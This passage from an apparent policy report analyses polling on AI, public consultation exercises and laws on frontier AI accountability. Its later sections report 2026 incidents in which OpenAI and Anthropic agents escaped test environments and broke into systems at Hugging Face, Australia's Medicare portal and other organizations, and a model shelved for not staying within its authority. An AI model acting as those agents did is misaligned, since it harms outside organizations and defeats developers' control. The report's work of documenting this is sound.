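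The 64 percent who said AI was moving too fast were not necessarily thinking about extinction. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by AP-NORC, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, said his main concern was his own job and then brought up the *Terminator* films. A politician who slowed AI down to prevent a catastrophe but did nothing about jobs might disappoint many of the 64 percent.

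### What the question does to the answer

CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI. About a week later, Quinnipiac found that 30 percent supported a temporary halt with a condition for ending it. Public opinion probably didn't change that much in a week, but a temporary halt is easier to support than stopping AI altogether.

Answers to questions about extinction depend just as much on the wording. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, only 33 percent said there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably be very concerned and still say the risk isn't high. Campaigners who say that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction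 and opponents who say that two-thirds don't think the risk is high can therefore both quote a poll accurately.

The same two polls had different results on AI's effect on people's own lives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. Respondents to the ABC poll were almost evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, with 50 percent saying good.

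Sponsors can also choose which alternatives to offer. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The pollsters asked people to choose between pairs of policies, and the AI Policy Institute reported these results:

| First option | Second option | Chose the first | Chose the second |
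|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |

Most of the 63 percent of voters who chose a ban in the last row evidently just preferred it to having no rules, since only 21 percent chose a ban when standards were the alternative. The institute was open about this and presented standards as the voters' first choice. But standards were also the moderate option of three, which usually attracts support, and voters could not say how strict the standards should be or who would write them.

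Pollsters often add a drawback to a question to find out whether people mean their answer. Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development," by 86 percent to 9. But 77 percent of the same people had said they wanted companies to slow down or stop, so for most of them the slowdown was a benefit. Asking whether they would give up a cheaper medicine or a pay raise for the standards would have been a harder test.

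Poll results also depend on how the pollster treats people without an opinion. In January 2023 a Monmouth University poll found 55 percent of Americans in favor of a federal agency to regulate AI, modeled on the one that approves drugs, and 41 percent against. That July the AI Policy Institute found 56 percent of voters in favor of a federal agency and 14 percent against, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported. Support was about the same in both polls, but opposition looks much smaller in the second because about 30 percent took neither side, compared with about 4 percent in the first.

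Americans were wary of AI in 2023, long before the incidents of 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's first poll that year, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. That 72 percent can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 77 percent, because the questions, sponsors and respondents were all different. Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years before. Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life in both March and September 2026 and found little change, although OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in between. Over the same six months, opposition to new data centers in people's own communities rose from 65 to 72 percent, according to the South Korean agency Newspim. People may react more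 to a data center near their home than to an attack they read about.

### Keeping up with China

AI executives often argue that strict rules would let China win the AI race. In a Gallup poll, 79 percent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But a similar share of Republicans and independents, and a larger share of Democrats, wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security.

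People can want both safe AI and competition with China, but most respondents in these polls put safety first when asked to choose. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. El Balad reported that in September 2026, 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of leading the race, while 69 percent still thought it important to compete with China. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which TIME reported, found similar doubts about racing China without limits.

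America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by the Republican Newt Gingrich, got a different result by asking which was the greater risk to American safety. More people chose the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than chose rapid AI development at home. The group advised that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions," but acknowledged that still only a minority favored rapid development.

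These results are compatible, because someone may think China is more dangerous than a careless American company and still want the company to be careful. The polls are fairly good evidence that most Americans reject a race without safety rules, but much weaker evidence of how large a Chinese lead people would accept, because none of the questions specified its size.

### Who should be in charge

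Americans agree that someone should restrain AI companies, but they disagree about who. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters wanted the tech industry itself to oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. One could report this as a win for the industry, the most popular single choice, or as 61 percent support for oversight by some part of government.

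Public opinion looks clearer when polls offer fewer options. In October 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly 7 in 10 likely voters in Georgia thought the federal government should do more to regulate AI rather than leaving companies to regulate themselves. But people may not trust the officials who would regulate it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

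An institute at the University of Toronto surveyed 24,000 people in 21 countries in 2023. Given a choice of who should regulate AI, people preferred the companies that develop it, yet only 21 percent said they trusted tech companies to regulate themselves. Perhaps they thought only the companies understood AI well enough to regulate it, but doubted they would do so honestly. A pollster who asked only one of the two questions could have reported either strong support for self-regulation or strong opposition to it, depending on the question.

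People outside the United States also want AI regulated. Axios cites an early 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. It also cites a separate survey in which 62 percent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. Confidence that governments could regulate AI varied much more, from 45 percent in Britain and 49 percent in the United States to 70 percent in India and 86 percent in China. The Chinese figure may be less reliable, because people there take a risk if they criticize their government.

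*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a German survey that let people explain their views more fully. The researchers gave a representative sample of 488 Germans scenarios in which AI offered legal advice or proposed how to settle a dispute, and asked what could go right or wrong and how they weighed the benefits against the risks. Respondents named a broad range of both, and many weighed them in some detail. This is modest evidence that people can reason about a particular use of AI if someone describes it to them. Asking whether AI in general is moving too fast gives them much less to reason about.

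### What happens when people hear more

If most people know little about AI, their opinions may change when they learn more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

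Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently leave people powerless, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though most didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates after about an hour, which may have been due more to the speaker than to the evidence.

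One of the two people running the study gave the talk, and no comparison group heard a different one. The audience was also unusual, since 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction before the talk. Kestin and Soares point out that in other polls using the same sentence, 70 percent of American voters agreed in 2023 and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are a poor guide to the rest of the university, much as the open meetings of GM Nation? were a poor guide to Britain.

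In October 2023, Stanford University and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held online discussions that moved opinion the other way. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed how chatbots should behave and came away somewhat more positive about AI's effects. Meta's participants were discussing ordinary chatbots and Soares's audience was discussing superintelligence, so both groups may have responded sensibly to what they heard. But a sponsor who chooses the topic and the experts has a lot of influence over what an "informed" public thinks.

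### Whether experts forecast AI better

Experts would have a better claim to overrule the public about AI if they could predict what it will do. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About half answered the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted for Harvard, about the chance of AI causing human extinction or leaving people permanently powerless. The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

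The wording of a question affected the experts' answers too. Grace's team asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. The team asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and with a 69-year gap between them, the field can't claim to know the timetable.

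Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a four-month forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters," people who had done very well in earlier prediction contests. The AI experts put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to Kestin and Soares, this was over a decade earlier than forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, had expected in 2021.

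Events with an 8.6 percent chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise can't prove the experts wrong, and they did better than the superforecasters on this question. The two groups were further apart on extinction, where nobody can score the forecasts in time to use them. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

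The experts' record is a fair reason to listen to them first on what AI will be able to do in a year or two. It gives them much less authority on whether AI will kill everyone, because there they must rely on judgment rather than records, as the engineers who misjudged the embankment did. The experts have also mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their calm is not a good reason to dismiss members of the public who think it is moving too quickly.

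### Asking people to write the rules

AI companies have also asked people for more than yes-or-no answers. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution," a written list of principles that the model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution, and about 1,000 American adults helped write another for the experiment.

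The organizers chose people to resemble the country in age, sex, income and region, but excluded those who knew nothing about AI chatbots. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and can add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike, so organizers can find statements that more than one group supports. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic's researchers then removed duplicate, irrelevant and hateful statements, left out those without enough agreement, and turned the rest into principles for training.

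About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests.

Participants could influence what went into an experimental model, but not whether Anthropic released it or used the principles elsewhere. The clearest lasting result came in March 2024, when Anthropic said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution because of this work. The addition is a real improvement for some users, but it is a small result from 38,000 votes.

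OpenAI began a broader experiment in May 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for "democratic inputs to AI," or ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner had strangers discuss policy on video calls with an AI moderator, and another used a chatbot to help people explain the values behind their opinions. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. Afterwards it set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 that team asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI changed some of the rules people disagreed with and declined to change others.

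OpenAI was frank about this, and many of the topics hardly needed a vote. But it chose the questions, ran the process and decided which answers to accept. It could cite the public's support when the public agreed with it and keep its own rule when they disagreed.

### Panels and official consultations

Governments have a better claim to consult the public, since they can make rules for every company. While Belgium chaired meetings of European Union ministers, 60 people in the country, chosen by lot, spent three weekends between February and April 2024 learning about AI and drafting recommendations. The panel could only advise, and it had little chance to change the text of the EU's AI Act, the law that would affect Belgians most, because negotiators had already agreed on the main text in December 2023. It could still influence how officials carried out the law.

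In autumn 2023, a campaign group brought together eleven members of the British public for a short People's Panel on AI during the government's first AI safety summit. The panel attended public events held alongside the summit, then recommended, among other things, that governments involve citizens more, as such panels tend to do.

Most official consultations are less ambitious. An agency publishes a document and invites comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three of these exercises:

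| Country | Subject | Submissions | Roughly one for every | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Supporting responsible AI | 510 | 52,000 people | Individuals, 36% of the published submissions |
| United States | Models that anyone can download and run | 326 | 1 million people | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia | A plan for adopting AI ethically | 73 | 700,000 people | Academics, 58% |

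None of the governments advertised its consultation widely. Australia did the most. It held a town hall, which 345 people joined online, and several smaller meetings, but it didn't say who attended. Only one of the 73 responses Colombia received was classed as coming from an individual.

These numbers are tiny, but one submission that points out a mistake may be more useful to a consultation than a thousand that agree with each other. Aaronson and Moreno's more serious complaint is that officials gave little sign of having used the submissions. People who wrote in couldn't tell whether anyone had considered their argument or why it had failed.

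It is hard, however, for outsiders to tell whether public comments influenced a decision. In July 2024 the American agency recommended against restricting downloadable models for the time being. This was roughly what many of the anonymous commenters wanted, but also what companies that publish such models wanted, so the result doesn't show whom the agency listened to. The Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI after its consultation, then dropped them in December 2025. Officials could have avoided some of this doubt by listing the main arguments they received and answering each one.

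The law often doesn't require even this much. Kieslich and colleagues note that the AI Act leaves companies to do most of the risk assessment for their own high-risk systems, with no duty to consult the people affected. Companies therefore help decide how much risk is acceptable in systems they profit from.

### Whether to build it at all

Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, objects that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist. It calls Anthropic's exercise little more than "dressed up 'market research,'" because the company alone decided what to do with the results. A chemical company would face the same complaint if it started building a plant and then asked the neighbors to choose its safety rules. Neighbors who didn't want the plant would have no useful way to say so, and the company could still advertise that it had consulted them.

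The objection is right about what these exercises covered. Anthropic's participants chose rules for a chatbot, OpenAI's grants funded ways to decide how AI should behave, and even the official consultations assumed that AI was coming. The Cambridge board, by contrast, could have advised its council to block the research at the Harvard laboratory.

But Anthropic could not have settled whether powerful AI should be built by asking the public. If 1,000 Americans had voted against building it and Anthropic had closed, OpenAI and Google would have carried on. Only governments can ask the public about the whole industry and enforce the answer, and for the most advanced systems that means mainly the American and Chinese governments. A company can therefore be excused for not holding a referendum, but it still isn't entitled to describe a survey about how a chatbot should behave as democratic control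 of AI.

Obsolete also asserts that no public would vote to build AI meant to replace human workers. The polls don't support a claim that definite. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, but "AI" in that question could mean anything from a cancer test to a machine smarter than any human. Support for a halt is higher when the question is about superhuman AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable.

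That question came from a sponsor with a stake in the answer, and "proven safe" is an attractive condition that engineers may never be able to meet. Still, the question is closer to the decision the companies are making than one about whether AI is good or bad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Obsolete quotes him suggesting that representative governments could one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. He may be right about editing a chatbot's instructions. But a legislature or a citizens' panel could reasonably take a year to decide whether to build a machine that could replace most workers, because that question is much bigger and changes less from month to month.

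## Who answers for decisions about frontier AI, 2025–2026

No legislature has decided whether anyone may build such a machine, so a few companies still choose when to train, test and release their most capable models. In 2026 those choices began to affect outsiders before release. During training or testing, several companies lost control of AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, and the agents broke into other organizations' systems.

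As with the chemical plant, it matters who makes the decision, who must be told about it, who can question it and who can stop it. Governments have some rules for the release of a model, but training and testing happen inside the company, and outsiders have mostly had to wait for the company to tell them what went wrong.

### Three incidents

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told others |
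|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organizations' systems | From April | July | July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 | By the end of July |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to July 9, though other reports date it to July 11–13. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible only on July 20, four days later.

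Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The earliest case was in April, according to Anadolu Agency, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. It announced the incidents within weeks of starting the review.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told a panel of scientific advisers on October 9 about similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organizations that test models for others, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

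### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that early on June 19 in Australia (still June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

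OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of training and test runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and it confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

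The agency learned of the incident 83 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notice it for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before telling the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He added that OpenAI had learned it was better to pass on partial information.

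Kwon was right to concede this. A chemical company that contaminates a neighbor's well may need weeks to measure the leak, but the neighbor would want to stop drinking the water at once. Services Australia could have started repairs in August, and its staff were well placed to help establish the facts because they ran the portal. Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

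The delay was a form of concealment, but Kwon's explanation doesn't suggest contempt for the public. OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding bad publicity, though this doesn't prove that's why it waited. The tabled messages show that Australian government staff were also concerned about publicity, worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach roughly two weeks after the email.

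Australia then achieved more of the elements of accountability than most countries have. OpenAI had to explain itself in public, and elected representatives could question it. Jo Briskey, who chaired the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable." Sam Altman declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports, but Kwon was senior enough to speak for the company. After a senator asked for them, a minister released documents in November that let outsiders check the dates.

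Consequences have been slower. OpenAI apologized and said it would notify victims immediately in future. It has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents. In October, Australian officials were still considering whether the breach had broken the law and whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory. OpenAI said it would welcome compulsory reporting. The Australian government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

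### What Europe can demand

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, so somebody outside the company can stop a release in Europe.

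Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but she still lacked an overall picture. She told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office wrote to both companies again on November 6 to ask how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The AI Office is still largely an outsider in Lippmann's sense, because it had to ask for this information four months after the Hugging Face attack.

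The Commission may have no power over these incidents, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers were already disputing the act's reach in October, when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the AI Office's questions. A Commission official said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market. On this reading, the Commission could not use the act to prevent such an escape.

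Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* mentions a broader theory that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accepted this theory, the Commission could examine how companies test their models as well as what they sell. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

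### What American states require

The United States has no comparable federal law, so several states have written their own. The table compares these laws as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describe them. Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they identify and reduce severe risks.

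| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | What else stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Summaries of risks from internal use every three months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duty to report | Independent audits of compliance |

New York's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too. The state opened a registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit,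 according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The summaries of internal use are a real improvement, because OpenAI's agents were doing internal work when they entered the Medicare portal. A regulator that hears only about released models would have had no reason to ask about those agents.

The RAISE Act gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the company establishes that it happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12, so if the act had already applied, OpenAI would have owed New York a report by about August 15, 26 days before it wrote to Australia. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI hadn't noticed the incident, and the 72 hours may never start for a company that never checks its records.

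The report would also have gone to New York State, not Services Australia. A law that protects outsiders would require companies to tell the system's owner as well. The incident might not have counted as critical, because the agent hurt nobody and legislators wrote these laws mainly with catastrophic risks in mind.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for incidents, so the largest fine for a first violation would pay for less than two days of that work. Companies may worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fines.

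Illinois's audits address a different weakness, since an outside auditor can find things that a company would rather not report. But compliance audits mostly check whether a company has followed the rules, including those it wrote itself, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. New York partly addresses this with a new research center at Binghamton University, which will test advanced systems independently and help the state review the frameworks.

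California's whistleblower protection matters because employees may be the only people who know about a problem. Older laws mostly protected people who reported crimes, which AI employees had complained about in "A Right to Warn." But none of the state duties described here lets a state order a company to stop training a model or hold back a release.

### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

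The federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order in December 2025, a White House framework in March 2026 and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of these is a statute, and their critics say only Congress can override state law.

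The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so in part. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new outline would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law would. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

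Companies reasonably complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard and says that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. His group's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, which the group simply assumes. The complaint about small businesses also barely applies to the FRONTIER Act or New York's law, since very few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations.

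The president would probably veto a strict law. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favors light regulation aimed at core concerns. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Democrats have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if everyone voted, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans support mandatory safety rules for frontier AI, but voting to override their own president's veto would be much harder.

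### Promises and pauses

President Trump has preferred voluntary agreements. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes layers of protection, starting with internal controls such as monitoring to keep models from entering other people's systems. Each company also promised an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and board oversight.

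On December 3 the White House announced dates for these promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31.

These measures could help. Better monitoring might have caught the Medicare incident within days. But none of the announced milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or lets anyone outside the company act on them, so the companies would answer only to their own boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would change this if a public body enforced the accord.

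Trump described a rougher kind of control in a November interview for the CBS program *60 Minutes*. He said the Justice Department had telephoned the head of a big AI company who was doing "something bad with AI" and told him to get ready for jail. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) reports that Trump wouldn't name the person. If the story is true, the government did impose a consequence of sorts, but the public can't tell what the company had done, whether the threat was justified, or whether officials would have treated a political ally the same way.

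The companies have also stopped work on their own initiative. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September the Associated Press reported a further pause in training OpenAI's latest models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training and testing in the summer of 2026.

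A company that shelves a finished product gives up revenue, so these decisions are better evidence of concern than a signature on an accord. They also show that stopping is technically possible. But OpenAI decided what to stop, and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start again. A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had loosened its promise so that it might continue without adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Sharma and Monalisa ask who could require an unwilling company to pause. In the United States, no law currently gives any official clear authority to do so.

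### Nobody elected them

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said much the same about his own position. On *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper pointed out that nobody had voted for such a massive change in society, and asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman. "No one, no one, honestly no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. CBS appears to have broadcast the exchange in November 2025, although the conservative website Townhall (2026) treated it as news in late 2026.

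In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used." International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he told CNN the same month that the technology "belongs to all of us." When CBS asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He suggested oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, and said this would take years to arrange.

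His fear of a single government is reasonable, because public ownership alone would not make AI accountable to the public. An elected government owned the atomic bomb, but American voters didn't know the bomb existed until the government had used it.

The timetable is harder to defend. Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, according to Obsolete. If he is right about that and about joint governance taking years, governments would take charge only after the companies had built it. His doubts about slow legislatures suggest an even longer gap. He has begun to fill it by committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Evaluators can ask questions from inside, but the terms they work under will determine whether they can tell the public what they find or stop anything.

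A Townhall article rejects the premise that somebody should have elected Amodei. It argues that a society that voted on every technological advance would stop advancing, because voters can't foresee where a technology will lead and fear would usually decide the vote. It also argues that AI companies already answer to customers, who reward useful products, and to a government that can regulate the effects. The article distinguishes legitimacy from competence, much as Estlund did, and holds that a vote provides only legitimacy.

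This is a good argument against a referendum on each new model. The argument about markets is weaker, because customers can punish a company by leaving, but a person whose details are on a government server can't protect them by canceling a ChatGPT subscription. Competition also rewards the company that moves first, and lost sales come too late to correct a company that has already caused an irreversible disaster.

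The article also concedes that democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches." Whether a private company may build a system that its own head thinks could threaten humanity is such a question. Representatives can settle it without requiring every voter to understand the technology, as Congress did, well or badly, when it created the AEC.

Obsolete objects that the public was never asked whether to build such systems. It asked Amodei whether any public would choose to allow recursive self-improvement if given a citizens' assembly or a referendum. The question implies that the answer is no, but a citizens' assembly might allow recursive self-improvement under conditions, as the Cambridge board did with recombinant DNA.

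Some politicians want Congress to make these decisions. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned publicly that people could lose control of such systems, the statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang had not offered to stop or asked the government to intervene. Fithian wanted "democratic government, not Big Tech, to set the agenda."

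In November 2026, Americans passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said data centers and AI had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates for Congress. Because the poll combined the two subjects, it can't separate voters who feared a catastrophe from those who feared a higher electricity bill. Residents can refuse a data center because it needs land and local permission, but they have no comparable way to refuse the training of a model in a building that already has its permits.

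### Secrecy, speed and China

Companies have a sound reason not to publish everything about a break-in until the system's owner has repaired the weakness, because a detailed account may help somebody else use it. The same risk makes telling the owner more urgent. OpenAI's email to Services Australia gave the agency what it needed without informing criminals, and the company could have sent it a month earlier.

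Confidential reporting can deal with much of the remaining problem. New York will receive incident reports through a secure portal. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in a state without its own law could then see New York's reports. But officials may keep the reports secret for their own convenience, as the AEC did with the Brookhaven study. A fixed date for publishing the facts, without the technical details, would guard against that.

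The pace of AI development is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. Detailed technical standards that a legislature writes for today's models may be obsolete before they take effect, but a duty to tell people within three days that an agent has entered their system doesn't go out of date in the same way. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, drew the opposite conclusion from Amodei's about the pace of change. He objected to a proposal that would stop states from passing certain AI laws for three years, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states must be free to respond (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

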